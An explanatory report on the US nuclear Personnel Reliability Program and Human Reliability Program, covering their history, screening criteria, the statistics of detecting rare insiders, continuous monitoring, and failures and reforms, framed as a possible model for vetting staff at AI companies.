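# The Personnel Reliability Program as a model for vetting trusted insiders

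## The two programs, whom they cover and how they began

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) is the US Department of Defense's system for deciding who may work with nuclear weapons, watching those people for as long as they hold the job, and removing them when doubts arise. The Human Reliability Program (HRP) is its counterpart at the Department of Energy. That department's laboratories and plants develop, build, move and take apart nuclear explosives, and store the plutonium and enriched uranium used in them.

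Fences, vaults and guards keep strangers away from a nuclear weapon. They do much less to stop the technician whose work is to open it, the officer who can launch it, or the guards themselves. These people are insiders, whose authorized access would let them steal, sabotage or misuse what they are trusted with. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), the regulation that governs HRP, includes in its definition of "access" being close enough to a nuclear explosive or its material to steal, tamper with or damage it "in spite of any controls". The programs are based on the premise that in some jobs controls are not enough, and security depends on the reliability of the person.

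Both programs look for people who are unfit for duty, as well as for spies and thieves. A crew member who is drunk, in shock after a death in the family or on a strong painkiller can do great harm without meaning to, and both departments want that person off the job, at least for a while.

Writers on AI security have recently proposed vetting the staff of companies that build the most capable AI models. Some have these nuclear programs in mind, but many are thinking of ordinary security clearances, which serve a different purpose.

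### What certification adds to a security clearance

A security clearance is a finding that a person may see classified information. Certification under PRP or HRP is a separate decision that a person is fit for a position the program covers. In PRP, the certifying official is usually the unit's commander or a delegate. In HRP, it is the senior federal manager at the site or someone that manager names.

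Both departments treat the clearance as an entry requirement. The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires PRP candidates to be eligible for Secret or Top Secret information, normally with an investigation that closed within the past five years. The certifying official then weighs health records, the personnel file and a personal interview. HRP candidates need a "Q" access authorization, the Energy Department's highest clearance, before anyone can certify them.

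Someone who loses a security clearance must also lose PRP certification, but many things can suspend or end certification without affecting the clearance. For example, if a doctor prescribes a missile officer medication that might slow reactions, PRP lets the commander take the officer off nuclear duty until the treatment ends, even though the medication is no reason to think the officer will leak secrets. The Energy Department's regulation similarly lets the certifying official refuse certification over a concern that security staff have already investigated and cleared, and any doubt about a candidate counts against the candidate.

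The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), the final rule for HRP, describes it as a security and safety program that includes some aspects of fitness for duty. Several people who commented on the draft rule had called HRP a fitness-for-duty program and wanted its requirements to vary with the demands of each job. The department rejected both the label and the request. Its description also fits PRP. In both programs, one official decides whether a person is loyal and honest and whether they are well enough to do the work.

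### Which jobs need certification

The Defense Department sorts PRP positions into two grades, critical and controlled. Critical positions generally involve both access and technical knowledge, while controlled positions involve access without technical knowledge. Jobs with no access are outside the program, even on a nuclear base.

| Grade | What the job gives | Examples | Clearance eligibility |
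|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access and technical knowledge, command of a nuclear unit, or control of launch codes | Missile crew members; bomber pilots; technicians who modify weapons or replace their short-lived parts | Top Secret |
| Controlled | Access without technical knowledge | Crane operators; loadmasters on aircraft that carry weapons as cargo; convoy escorts | Secret |
| Outside PRP | No access | Clerks and cooks in a nuclear unit | None under PRP |

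In practice, the two grades differ mainly in the depth of the background investigation, since candidates for both must meet the same standards of reliability. People who receive and hand out sealed authenticators, the codes that prove an order is genuine, hold critical positions although they may never go near a warhead. So do people who work on those points of the command-and-control network where one failure could come close to disabling the system. A bomb-disposal technician who would carry out the final work of making a damaged weapon safe also holds a critical position, while one who only supports the initial response to an accident needs no PRP certification.

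Officials who certify others must first be screened and certified themselves by a more senior reviewing official. They hold the same grade as the most sensitive job in their unit. The department wants no more positions than the mission requires, so certifying officials must also review their list of positions every year and cancel those they no longer need.

The Pentagon must ensure that NATO allies whose troops have access to US nuclear weapons run a program equivalent to PRP.

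HRP has no grades. The Energy Department requires certification for four kinds of position:

- jobs with access to Category I special nuclear material, broadly the quantities and forms of plutonium and enriched uranium of most use to a bomb-maker, or with responsibility for moving or protecting it;
- jobs that involve nuclear explosive duties, or working with, guarding or transporting nuclear explosives and certain of their components;
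- jobs with access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect such cargo on the road;
- any other job that could significantly affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage", if a senior official approves its inclusion.

The transport category is unusual because it depends on what a person knows and does not require them to handle anything. Commenters on the draft rule asked why HRP did not also cover people with access to information about weapons of mass destruction in general. The department replied that it was merging two existing programs and did not think it appropriate to expand the population they covered.

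Before nominating a job under the last, open-ended category, a manager must analyze its risks and consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary. If they would, and they are feasible, the site must adopt them instead. This order is sensible because vetting is intrusive and fallible, and psychological evaluations and drug tests are unnecessary for a job redesigned so that nobody in it can do serious damage.

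### The two-person rule

Certification is one of two protections against harm by a trusted person. The other is the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with certain critical components and codes. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong or forbidden.

The rule makes a screen that lets through a few untrustworthy people much less dangerous, because any one of them needs an accomplice or an inattentive partner. If, for illustration, one certified person in a thousand would misuse their access and supervisors paired people at random, both members of a pair would be untrustworthy in about one case in a million. The protection is weaker in practice, because people recruit friends, defer to seniors and stop paying attention after many quiet shifts.

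The two protections are combined in the rule on interim certification, which a commander may grant while a background investigation is still open. Two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team. Without this rule, a unit in a hurry could leave two people whose investigations were unfinished alone with a weapon. Badges and entry lists must show who has interim certification so that the guards at the entrance can enforce the rule.

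The rule does not cover every job. The Defense Department's list of PRP positions includes some in which a person "acting alone" would have the opportunity to divert significant quantities of nuclear material. The case for certification is strongest for these jobs because there is no partner to prevent a diversion.

### How the programs began

The usual account of PRP's origin starts at RAF Sculthorpe, a base in Norfolk, England, from which the US Air Force flew nuclear-capable bombers. In 1958 an American sergeant there reportedly shut himself in a building that held nuclear bombs and threatened to shoot himself. The Air Force introduced a formal screening system in 1962, and the wider Defense Department had adopted the approach by 1965. This sequence comes from later retellings, and it is plausible but unproven that the incident led to the program.

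An exchange in the House of Commons in January 1963 at least fits the timing. According to Hansard (1963), a member asked the Minister of Defence, Peter Thorneycroft, how the government checked that people with access to nuclear weapons in Britain were free from mental instability and drunkenness. Thorneycroft pointed to selection and training, and added that "no one man can initiate their use". The Labour member Frank Allaun then spoke of such precautions "both here and in America", so the American measures were evidently no secret by then. Allaun also asked whether the minister was certain that anyone could detect such tendencies without fail. Thorneycroft did not answer this, and said instead that it would be very dangerous to have a drunk or unstable person in charge of any weapon.

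The Defense Department later created separate versions of the program for people who worked with chemical and biological agents. The current PRP manual covers only nuclear duties.

The Energy Department's HRP grew out of two programs with different purposes. The department set up the Personnel Security Assurance Program (PSAP) in 1989 for people who had access to special nuclear material or could otherwise do unacceptable damage to national security. PSAP was formally an access authorization program, so it was closely related to the clearance system. The Personnel Assurance Program (PAP) covered people who worked hands-on with nuclear explosives and was meant to prevent an accidental or unauthorized detonation. The department put PAP into regulation only in 1998, but the procedures were much older.

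By 2002 the two programs had grown so alike that the Department of Energy could no longer justify the money and time it spent running both. It proposed merging them that July, in *Human Reliability Program* (2002), and held hearings in Albuquerque, Livermore, Amarillo and Oak Ridge, all close to major nuclear weapons sites. It received 212 written comments and 41 spoken ones. It published the final rule in January 2004, and the rule took effect on 22 April.

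The merger mostly extended each program's stricter requirements to everyone in HRP. All of them now had to undergo psychological evaluation, previously required only of PAP's bomb workers, and complete an annual security questionnaire, previously required only in PSAP. Random alcohol testing was new for everyone. The department stopped covering positions with direct access to the control areas of reactors that produced nuclear material.

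PRP is based on internal Defense Department policy, while HRP is a federal regulation, issued under the Atomic Energy Act and other statutes after public notice and comment. The Defense Department calls PRP "the commander's program", and the commander alone is accountable for judging who is fit. Military services may not add requirements to PRP, but the Energy Department's contractors may hold their staff to stricter employment standards than HRP sets.

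### How many people the programs cover

The best public count of people in PRP comes from *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. It lists 10,603 people at the end of 2016: 5,919 in the Air Force, 3,880 in the Navy, 693 in the Marine Corps and 111 in the Army. The count covers military personnel, so it probably leaves out the civilians and contractors who also hold PRP positions.

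That figure is small partly because the Air Force had just moved its guards out of PRP. Until 2016, its nuclear security forces had to qualify under both PRP and Arming and Use of Force, the Air Force's standards for carrying a weapon on duty. Reviews ordered by the Secretary of Defense in 2014 found the double requirement redundant, and Air Force officials told GAO that it left them short of guards who qualified under both. The Air Force therefore added the Pentagon's reliability requirements to the arming standards and, in February 2016, made those standards the only test for its security forces. At the end of that year, 36,464 people at nuclear and non-nuclear bases were certified under them. Adding the two groups gives 47,067, but most of the larger group never needed PRP certification, so the total is a poor measure of how many people work around nuclear weapons.

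The change also forced the Air Force to review 3,167 security personnel whom PRP had earlier rejected or removed, and it found that 2,628 could regain eligibility. Some of the original reasons no longer applied, such as an injury that had healed, and the rules no longer included others, such as poor job performance after hypnosis.

PRP shrank considerably between 1975 and 1990. No later public count by service seems to exist, although every part of the Defense Department that runs a PRP must report its numbers each February. The Energy Department does not appear to publish a headcount for HRP.

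### The rules now in force

PRP's parent policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), an instruction that took effect on 27 April 2016. The detailed rules are in the manual of January 2015, last amended on 9 May 2022 with only administrative changes. That version was still current in July 2026, according to *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The Department of the Air Force has its own manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, which was revised to cover the Space Force and to help certifying officials decide more efficiently. It dates from 3 April 2024, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force manual on the nuclear weapons personnel reliability program* (2024).

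HRP's rules are in Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Energy Department rewrote the main procedures in April 2018 and amended them in June 2023.

In May 2026, following an executive order on energy regulation, the Department of Energy issued a rule that would have given many of its regulations, including HRP, an expiry date. *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended most of the affected parts after one year unless the department extended them. HRP and six others would have had five years, because the Secretary of Energy judged that they bore on the protection of staff, facilities, materials and information. Critics objected that regulations could expire even if the department never held the public consultations it had promised. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based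 Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal was still pending then. If the department adopts it unchanged, HRP will lapse unless the Secretary or a delegate renews it at least once every five years.

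## How a person is certified, and what screening can detect

For nuclear duties, the Department of Defense counts people as reliable if they are honest, trustworthy, emotionally stable, good at their job and of "unquestioned loyalty" to the country. The program's parent instruction of 2016 lists nine "essential elements", which the PRP manual mentions but does not repeat. Each person must:

- be a US citizen;
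- hold a security clearance, with a new investigation every five years;
- be fully qualified for the job;
- have a certifying official verify their reliability before they start;
- remain under continuous evaluation;
- have a medical evaluation;
- have a certifying official review their personnel file;
- have a personal interview with that official;
- meet four qualifying criteria.

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) applies the same nine elements to the guards who no longer belong to PRP.

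The four qualifying criteria are broad. The person must be dependable, alert and technically proficient. They must adapt well to change, including in an emergency. They must be well adjusted, emotionally stable, honest, loyal and of sound judgment. They must also have a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", which would presumably rule out anyone unwilling to help use one.

### One candidate's path through PRP

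Suppose the Air Force wants a sergeant to replace short-lived parts in nuclear weapons. This is a critical position, so the sergeant must be eligible for Top Secret information. Investigators search records and interview people who know the sergeant, and a central office decides on eligibility. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the commander, as certifying official, confirms that the sergeant is eligible rather than repeating that work. The commander also reads the results of the investigation where appropriate, and may ask for a new one if serious adverse information has since come to light.

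If the sergeant's investigation is out of date, the commander can still grant interim certification once a new investigation is open. The old one must have closed within the past five years if it supports Secret eligibility, or the past ten if it supports Top Secret. The sergeant must still complete every other step. PRP reserves polygraph tests for designated jobs in nuclear command and control, whose holders take them at random, so the sergeant's certification does not require one.

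Trained medical staff read the sergeant's medical, mental health and dental records and refer anything questionable to a clinician called the competent medical authority. Only that clinician decides which facts bear on reliability and passes them to the commander, who decides whether they make the sergeant unsuitable. If the records are inadequate, the clinician evaluates the sergeant directly and adds a mental health consultation if there is reason to. The manual requires no routine psychological test, so a candidate with unremarkable records can pass this stage without meeting a psychologist.

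The commander also reads the sergeant's personnel file and any other official or local information about the sergeant's conduct. The commander must then interview the sergeant personally, separately from any routine welcome briefing. The interview covers the program's standards, the sergeant's duty to report any personal problem that could affect the work, and colleagues' role in reporting such problems. The sergeant must also take a drug test and show the potential to master the job. The commander then makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment".

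### Which findings disqualify a candidate

Six findings lead to automatic rejection under PRP, or to removal if the person already holds certification. They apply to anyone who:

- fails or refuses prescribed treatment after a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder;
- has illegally trafficked, grown, processed, made or sold drugs, including cannabis;
- has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks;
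- has a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder;
- has had their security clearance revoked;
- has lost the certifying official's confidence in their reliability.

The last of these is a matter of judgment, since a commander can reject someone without establishing any particular fault. The rule on flashbacks is the harshest, because a rejected candidate can requalify only if the reason for the rejection no longer exists, and past LSD use cannot be changed.

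The commander weighs everything else under nine headings: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. For each, the Department of Defense lists reasons for concern and circumstances that may outweigh them. Unpaid debts count against a candidate, for example, but less so if they followed a divorce or a medical emergency and the candidate is making an honest effort to repay them. Cannabis use before joining the military does not necessarily disqualify a candidate.

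ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) compares these headings with the government's guidelines for security clearances. The two lists are similar, but the PRP list has no heading for allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior or outside activities, and adds one for sexual harassment and assault. Loyalty is still one of the qualifying criteria, but the commander has to rely mainly on the clearance investigation to reveal foreign ties.

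The Department of the Air Force's manual forbids commanders to use PRP as a "quality control tool" that rejects people solely for "risk avoidance". The Energy Department's rule, by contrast, encourages officials to be cautious by counting any doubt against the candidate.

### How HRP differs

An HRP candidate faces more examinations than a PRP candidate and repeats most of them every year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the candidate first signs releases that let the department collect and share personal information. The candidate's supervisor then reports any concerns from personal knowledge. The regulation lists 13 kinds of concern, including arrests, suicide attempts, moodiness, money trouble and repeated absence, and ends with "any unusual conduct".

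The employer must first give a doctor an analysis of the job's tasks, so that the doctor can judge the candidate's eyesight, hearing or heart condition against the work. The doctor then takes a medical history, examines the candidate and orders laboratory tests. A clinical psychologist gives the candidate a psychological test and an interview whose questions can change with the answers. Once certified, the person repeats the interview every year and the test every third year.

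The candidate also takes a drug test and a breath test for alcohol, and must repeat both at random at least once every 12 months. Anyone with a confirmed alcohol reading of at least 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual American drink-driving limit, is sent home and may not do HRP work for 24 hours.

A management official considers all these results and makes a recommendation. According to the Department of Energy's plain-language guide to HRP, the security review comes last. In this review, a specialist checks the candidate's security file, which the annual questionnaire keeps up to date. The certifying official then decides whether to certify the candidate. Candidates for certain jobs must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test.

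| | PRP | HRP |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological evaluation | Consultation only if there is reason for one | Interview every year; test at entry and every third year |
| Alcohol test | Not routine | Before certification, then at random at least once a year |
| Past use of hallucinogens | Permanent bar if the drug could cause flashbacks | Allowed after five years without use or flashbacks, given a good work record |
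| Renewal | None at fixed intervals, apart from the five-year reinvestigation | Every 12 months |
| Basis of the decision | The commander's own review and interview, with medical advice | Reports from a supervisor, doctor, psychologist, manager and security specialist |

The Personnel Reliability Program leaves the certification decision to someone who will work near the candidate and can notice changes later. That person also needs the job filled, so they have a reason to overlook doubts. The Human Reliability Program relies more on specialists, who have less at stake but may see the candidate only once a year.

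### Searching for a few spies among thousands

Both programs screen large numbers of people to find the very few who would betray their trust. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a worked example to show why this is hard. The council, which advises the US government on science, wrote the report at the request of the Energy Department, which had begun polygraphing some staff at its weapons laboratories.

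The example imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gives a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person, not the percentage of results that are correct. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The number of people who fail depends on how suspicious a result has to be before examiners count it as a failure.

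With a sensitive setting, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail the test, so only 0.5 percent of those who fail are spies. With a strict setting, 2 spies and 39 loyal employees fail. The share of spies rises to 4.9 percent, but the other 8 spies pass. The strict test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but that figure means little because a test that passed everyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

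The same rates apply to a smaller employer. The sensitive setting catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 16 percent of everyone else, while the strict setting catches 20 percent and wrongly flags about 0.4 percent. An invented workforce of 2,000 people with 2 spies would give these average results:

| Setting | Spies flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
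| Sensitive | 1.6 of 2 | About 320 of 1,998 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 0.4 of 2 | About 8 of 1,998 | 4.9% |

The shares are the same as before because the base rate, the proportion of spies in the workforce, is still one in a thousand. But chance matters more when there are only two spies to find. If their results are independent, the strict test misses both 64 percent of the time, and the sensitive test misses at least one 36 percent of the time, even though it flags 320 loyal colleagues.

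Real polygraph screening is probably worse than this. The median accuracy index was 0.86 in one group of data sets that the National Research Council analyzed. All 57 studies the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four imitated screening. A question about a particular theft has a clear answer, but a screening question, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, may not. A trained spy may also learn to control the responses the machine records.

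The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It thought the tests might still deter some violations and prompt some confessions, but those effects depend on people believing the tests work.

### Combining checks, and looking for commoner problems

PRP and HRP each use several checks, so the polygraph example does not measure how well either program works. Several checks can do better than one, particularly if only the people who fail the first take the second. Suppose the 1,606 people who failed the sensitive polygraph took a second, independent test with the same error rates. It would flag about 6 of the 8 spies and 256 of the loyal employees. Spies would then make up 2.4 percent of those flagged, about five times the earlier share.

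PRP and HRP mostly combine their checks differently, in that a bad enough result on any one of them can keep a person out. This catches more spies but raises more false alarms. If failing either of two independent tests counted, the tests at the sensitive setting would together flag 96 percent of spies and 29 percent of everyone else. Real checks are not independent, though, since a supervisor, a doctor and an investigator may all hear about the same divorce and all miss the same secret. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods in sequence, as doctors do, but found no serious research on sequential screening.

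A better defense of the programs is that they also look for problems much more common than espionage. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 of the 2,000 employees drink heavily enough to be unfit for their work. A screen with the same error rates as the sensitive setting would flag 80 of them and 304 other people, so about one in five of those flagged would have the problem. The strict setting would flag 20 heavy drinkers and only 7 others. These proportions are higher than in the earlier example because the base rate is 50 times higher, not because the test is more accurate.

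Drinking is also easier to confirm than spying. A doctor who suspects drinking can order blood tests or repeat the examination, but a polygraph examiner has no more accurate test for checking a failed result. Both programs are therefore probably better at finding people who are unfit for duty than at finding spies.

### Whether screening predicts misconduct

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reviewed the evidence on other kinds of test while considering how to vet people who work with dangerous pathogens. It found good support for using integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty, past misconduct and attitudes to rules, to help predict theft, absenteeism and poor performance at work. But it found no research linking the scores to the kinds of misconduct that matter for national security. A link is plausible because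 people who break one rule are more likely to break others, but someone willing to steal office equipment may still refuse to help a terrorist.

Personality tests have a similar gap. Employers use the best-known one, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to look for mental disorders in candidates for jobs such as police officer, pilot and nuclear plant worker. But the research that the National Research Council reviewed found mental illness no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. HRP's psychological test must be "scientifically validated", and it may well find people whose condition makes them unsafe at work, but that isn't evidence that it can find a mentally healthy person motivated by a cause.

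Financial checks may also be less useful for detecting spies than they once were. The council cites a Defense Department analysis of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the only motive for 74 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only one person (7 percent) among those who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties were the only motive for 57 percent of the later group. That group is very small, and money was one of several motives in many of its cases. Even so, the figures suggest that the clearance investigation's questions about foreign ties matter at least as much as PRP's questions about debt.

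None of this research measures whether PRP or HRP certification as a whole predicts later behavior. Such a study would be difficult because serious betrayals are rare, and because the programs exclude the people they judge most likely to commit them, so nobody learns what those people would have done. The Air Force's review of the security staff whom PRP had rejected or removed offers a partial solution to the second problem, because researchers could compare the later records of those who regained eligibility with those of colleagues whom PRP had never turned away.

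## Monitoring, removal and the record of failures

Screening assesses people when they apply, but many of the problems that make people unfit for nuclear work begin later. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that the Navy discharged 8.7 percent of a group of 11,000 recruits for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment. Certified people are probably healthier than these ordinary recruits, but some of them will also fall ill, start drinking or run into debt. Both departments therefore use continuous evaluation to monitor certified people's conduct, health and circumstances.

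### What people must report

Everyone in PRP must report any behavior or circumstance, their own or a colleague's, that might affect reliability. The Department of Defense tells commanders to observe their people "on a frequent and consistent basis". Certified people must agree to let officials look at their medical, police and employment records and credit reports. Reservists are harder to observe because they spend most of the year in civilian jobs. Commanders can make up for this with extra interviews, drug tests, credit checks or calls to the civilian employer.

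Medical staff tell the commander only part of what they know. When someone seeks help after a traumatic event, for example, the clinician reports the relevant diagnosis and treatment but not the event itself. A victim of sexual assault who has chosen a confidential report gets more protection, because the clinician can ask for a suspension without revealing the assault. People would probably disclose less if everything they told a doctor reached their commander.

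HRP's rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, are more detailed. Certified people must immediately tell the site's doctor or psychologist about any condition that needs medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see one of them in person before going back to normal duties. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift.

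The Department of the Air Force gives all its military PRP members a drug test every calendar year. In HRP, anyone who fails to appear within two hours of being called for a random test counts as having refused it. HRP sites also test people after accidents and unsafe practices, or on reasonable suspicion. At least two supervisors or managers must agree to a test on suspicion, and one of them must be in the person's own chain of supervision or be a designated doctor or psychologist.

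### From a report to a decision

If a colleague reports that a PRP technician has been talking about suicide, the commander must suspend the technician until a mental health professional has made an assessment. Suspension takes someone off nuclear duty without starting decertification, which is permanent removal from PRP unless a senior official later reinstates the person. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the commander can extend it three months at a time to a maximum of one year.

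If the assessment is reassuring, the technician goes back to work. If the commander decides that the technician no longer meets PRP's standards, the commander must give the reasons in writing within 15 working days. A more senior reviewing official then examines the case, and can ask the clinician, the commander or the technician for more information. If that official agrees, the decertification goes on the technician's permanent record.

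A decertified person can return only if the reason for removal no longer exists, the head of the service or agency approves, and the person passes the initial screening again. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must also complete intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

In HRP, a supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must immediately stop that worker's HRP duties. The supervisor must also keep the worker out of areas that hold special nuclear material, even under escort, and tell the management official within 24 hours. This temporary removal is a precaution rather than a finding of unfitness, and is not in itself a reason to cut the worker's pay. If the concern remains, the case goes to the certifying official and then to the site's senior federal manager, who can revoke the certification.

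The two programs differ most in what happens next. ClearanceJobs describes the appeal rights in each military service:

| | PRP | HRP |
|---|---|---|
| First review | A more senior official reviews every decertification | The person can ask the manager to reconsider, or request a hearing |
| Chance to respond | Written rebuttal in the Army and Navy | Written response, or testimony and witnesses at the hearing |
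| Further appeal | Navy: appeal against the reviewing official's decision. Air Force: request for reconsideration by a higher authority | Review by an Under Secretary after a hearing |

HRP gives people a much better chance to be heard than PRP does, but it is still hard for them to win. An administrative judge presides over the hearing, witnesses testify under oath, and the person whose certification was revoked can cross-examine them and bring a lawyer at their own expense. To win, the person has to show that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge cannot consider evidence that the person has recovered or reformed since the manager's decision, and any doubt counts against the person, as it does at certification.

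### How many people PRP has removed

Abrams, a researcher at Stanford University, collected the Defense Department's yearly figures for 1975 to 1990. The figures show that the share of members removed from PRP fell as the program shrank.

| Year | People in PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
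| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse caused 30 percent of the 66,133 decertifications over the whole period. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20 percent, courts-martial and similar misconduct for 16 percent, poor attitude for 15 percent, alcohol for 11 percent and negligence for 8 percent. No later breakdown by cause seems to be public.

The share of members removed fell mainly between 1983 and 1986. Abrams thought the most important reason was the "zero tolerance" drug policy that the military had introduced in 1981, along with widespread urine tests. Removals for drugs fell while removals for alcohol rose, which supports this explanation. Better initial screening might also have helped. Automated security systems had reduced the need for guards, so the program may have included fewer of them, which would have lowered the share if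 guards were removed more often than other members. Laxer monitoring would also have lowered it, but Abrams saw no evidence of that.

The 1990 figures do not support Abrams's further conclusion that "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" were still in the nuclear forces at any one time. Commanders had found and removed those 1,900 people over a year, so they were no longer serving in PRP at the end of it.

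The number still serving depends on how long problems last before anyone acts on them. If the 1,900 had been unfit for an average of three months before removal, about 475 would have been on duty at any moment. If the average was two years, the number would have been about 3,800. Neither estimate includes people who went undetected. Not everyone who lost certification was unstable, either. Psychiatric or behavioral problems caused about 27 percent of the 1990 removals, or roughly 500, and many of the other people removed had broken rules or lost interest in the work. The true number of unstable people could have been higher or lower than 1,900.

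### The deaths at Bangor

The best evidence about the people PRP missed comes from individual cases. Bangor, a submarine base in Washington State, had about 5,000 servicemen, 1,024 of them certified under PRP. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men connected with the base killed themselves or other people. All four had been certified, and recent reviews had found no reason to remove any of them.

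Lance Corporal Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. For several weeks beforehand, he had talked about killing himself, pierced his arms with a needle and thread, and said he was the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. According to Abrams, Jelly would have lost his certification if anyone had reported this behavior.

Shyam Drizpaul worked on the submarine *Michigan* as a fire-control technician, a type of job that the PRP classes as critical. He shot two crewmates dead, killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and then killed himself. Navy investigators later learned that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but that his superiors had heard none of this.

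The other two cases are less clear. Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on the *Alaska*, suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering their advertisement. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no problem with his screening. Commander William Pawlyk, who had earlier commanded a submarine group at Bangor, stabbed a man and a woman to death while he headed a reserve unit in Oregon. Abrams describes no warning signs in either case, so perhaps no reasonable system would have identified these men.

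Peer reporting failed in the cases of Jelly and Drizpaul. A better psychological test at entry might have helped, but their behavior already justified removal, and the commander didn't know about it. Colleagues may keep quiet out of loyalty, because they think someone is joking, or because they assume somebody else has already reported the behavior.

The Navy ordered a complete review of its PRP after the deaths. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) found that the Defense Department was revising its rules to put more emphasis on peer reporting. The department was also considering formal training for the staff who run the program, more specific screening criteria and periodic reinvestigations.

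Abrams also wanted a medical examination for every candidate, standardized psychological tests and an interview to assess emotional stability. HRP now requires all three, but PRP still does not.

### Later cases

In 2018 the Associated Press reported that airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had bought, distributed and used LSD for months before investigators caught them in 2016. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen. Peer reporting failed again, since members of the group had reason to protect one another, and random testing failed because the military's standard drug test did not cover LSD. PRP's lifetime ban for LSD use has little effect if people can take the drug with little risk of detection.

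The exam cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which became public in 2014, had a different cause. Missile officers there cheated on tests of job knowledge. The Department of Defense (2014), in its *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, blamed a culture in which scores decided careers, though it did not excuse the officers. Under PRP, a pattern of dishonesty is a reason to doubt someone's reliability, so any officer who knew about the cheating should have reported it. But the main failure was outside PRP, because the Air Force had given generally capable people a strong reason to cheat, and removing those involved would not have changed that.

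### When inspections took over

The independent review was one of two that the Secretary of Defense ordered in 2014 after incidents in the nuclear forces. The reviewers visited 13 Navy and Air Force nuclear sites and concluded that PRP was wasteful, harmful and failing to help commanders judge who was fit for duty. Abrams had called for more systematic monitoring, but the reviewers thought PRP already had too much procedure.

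They traced much of the problem to inspections, which had become more demanding after the Air Force moved nuclear weapons between bases without authorization in 2007. Inspectors went through hundreds of personnel and medical files looking for errors. GAO reported that inspectors cited units for using the wrong color of ink on a form. One person's mistake could cause a whole submarine or air wing to fail its inspection.

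Commanders protected themselves by adding steps that the Pentagon did not require. Many suspended people for every off-base medical or dental appointment. Some suspended people for a sprained ankle or a broken finger, or because an eye examination might make them briefly sensitive to light. One medical official responsible for four sites insisted on fully reviewing every new arrival's records, which could keep people from useful work for six to eight weeks. The Pentagon had already dropped most of the extra requirements from its own rules, but the reviewers found no commander who had ended these practices.

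Most of this effort went into the wrong risks. In 2010 a Defense Science Board task force asked commanders and PRP staff whether a new medicine or stress over work, family or money posed the greater danger. They considered stress by far the greater concern, yet most of the paperwork was about medicine. More thorough checks of medical files would not have revealed what Jelly's and Drizpaul's colleagues knew. Critics could therefore be right both that PRP had too many records checks and that it had too little honest reporting.

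The review also contains some evidence that PRP discouraged people from getting medical care. Some especially conscientious people went without examinations and treatment they needed because a suspension would leave their teammates short-handed. The reviewers gave no numbers, and the motive they described was loyalty rather than fear of losing certification. Fear may well have the same effect, but the review does not show this. Other people escaped unpleasant duty by saying they were "stressed", which got them suspended. Service members called this "playing the card". A program that relies on self-reports has to make honest reporting easy without making a false report an easy way out of work.

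### The reforms and their effects

The Defense Department rewrote its rules in 2015 and 2016 around the nine essential elements of reliability. It abolished temporary decertification, which commanders had to impose as soon as they received information that appeared to justify removal. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) made the same change for sailors and Marines. Commanders can still suspend people, but they have more freedom to decide whether a report warrants it.

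The Air Force created a central office to check the files of people moving into PRP jobs. Previously, the commander of the unit a person was leaving did this, often with little experience of nuclear work. Officials told GAO that these commanders applied the standards too strictly or too loosely, and often finished late. The central office now sends a recommendation to the new commander, who still makes the final decision. The Air Force also stopped repeating these checks when someone moved directly from one PRP job to another.

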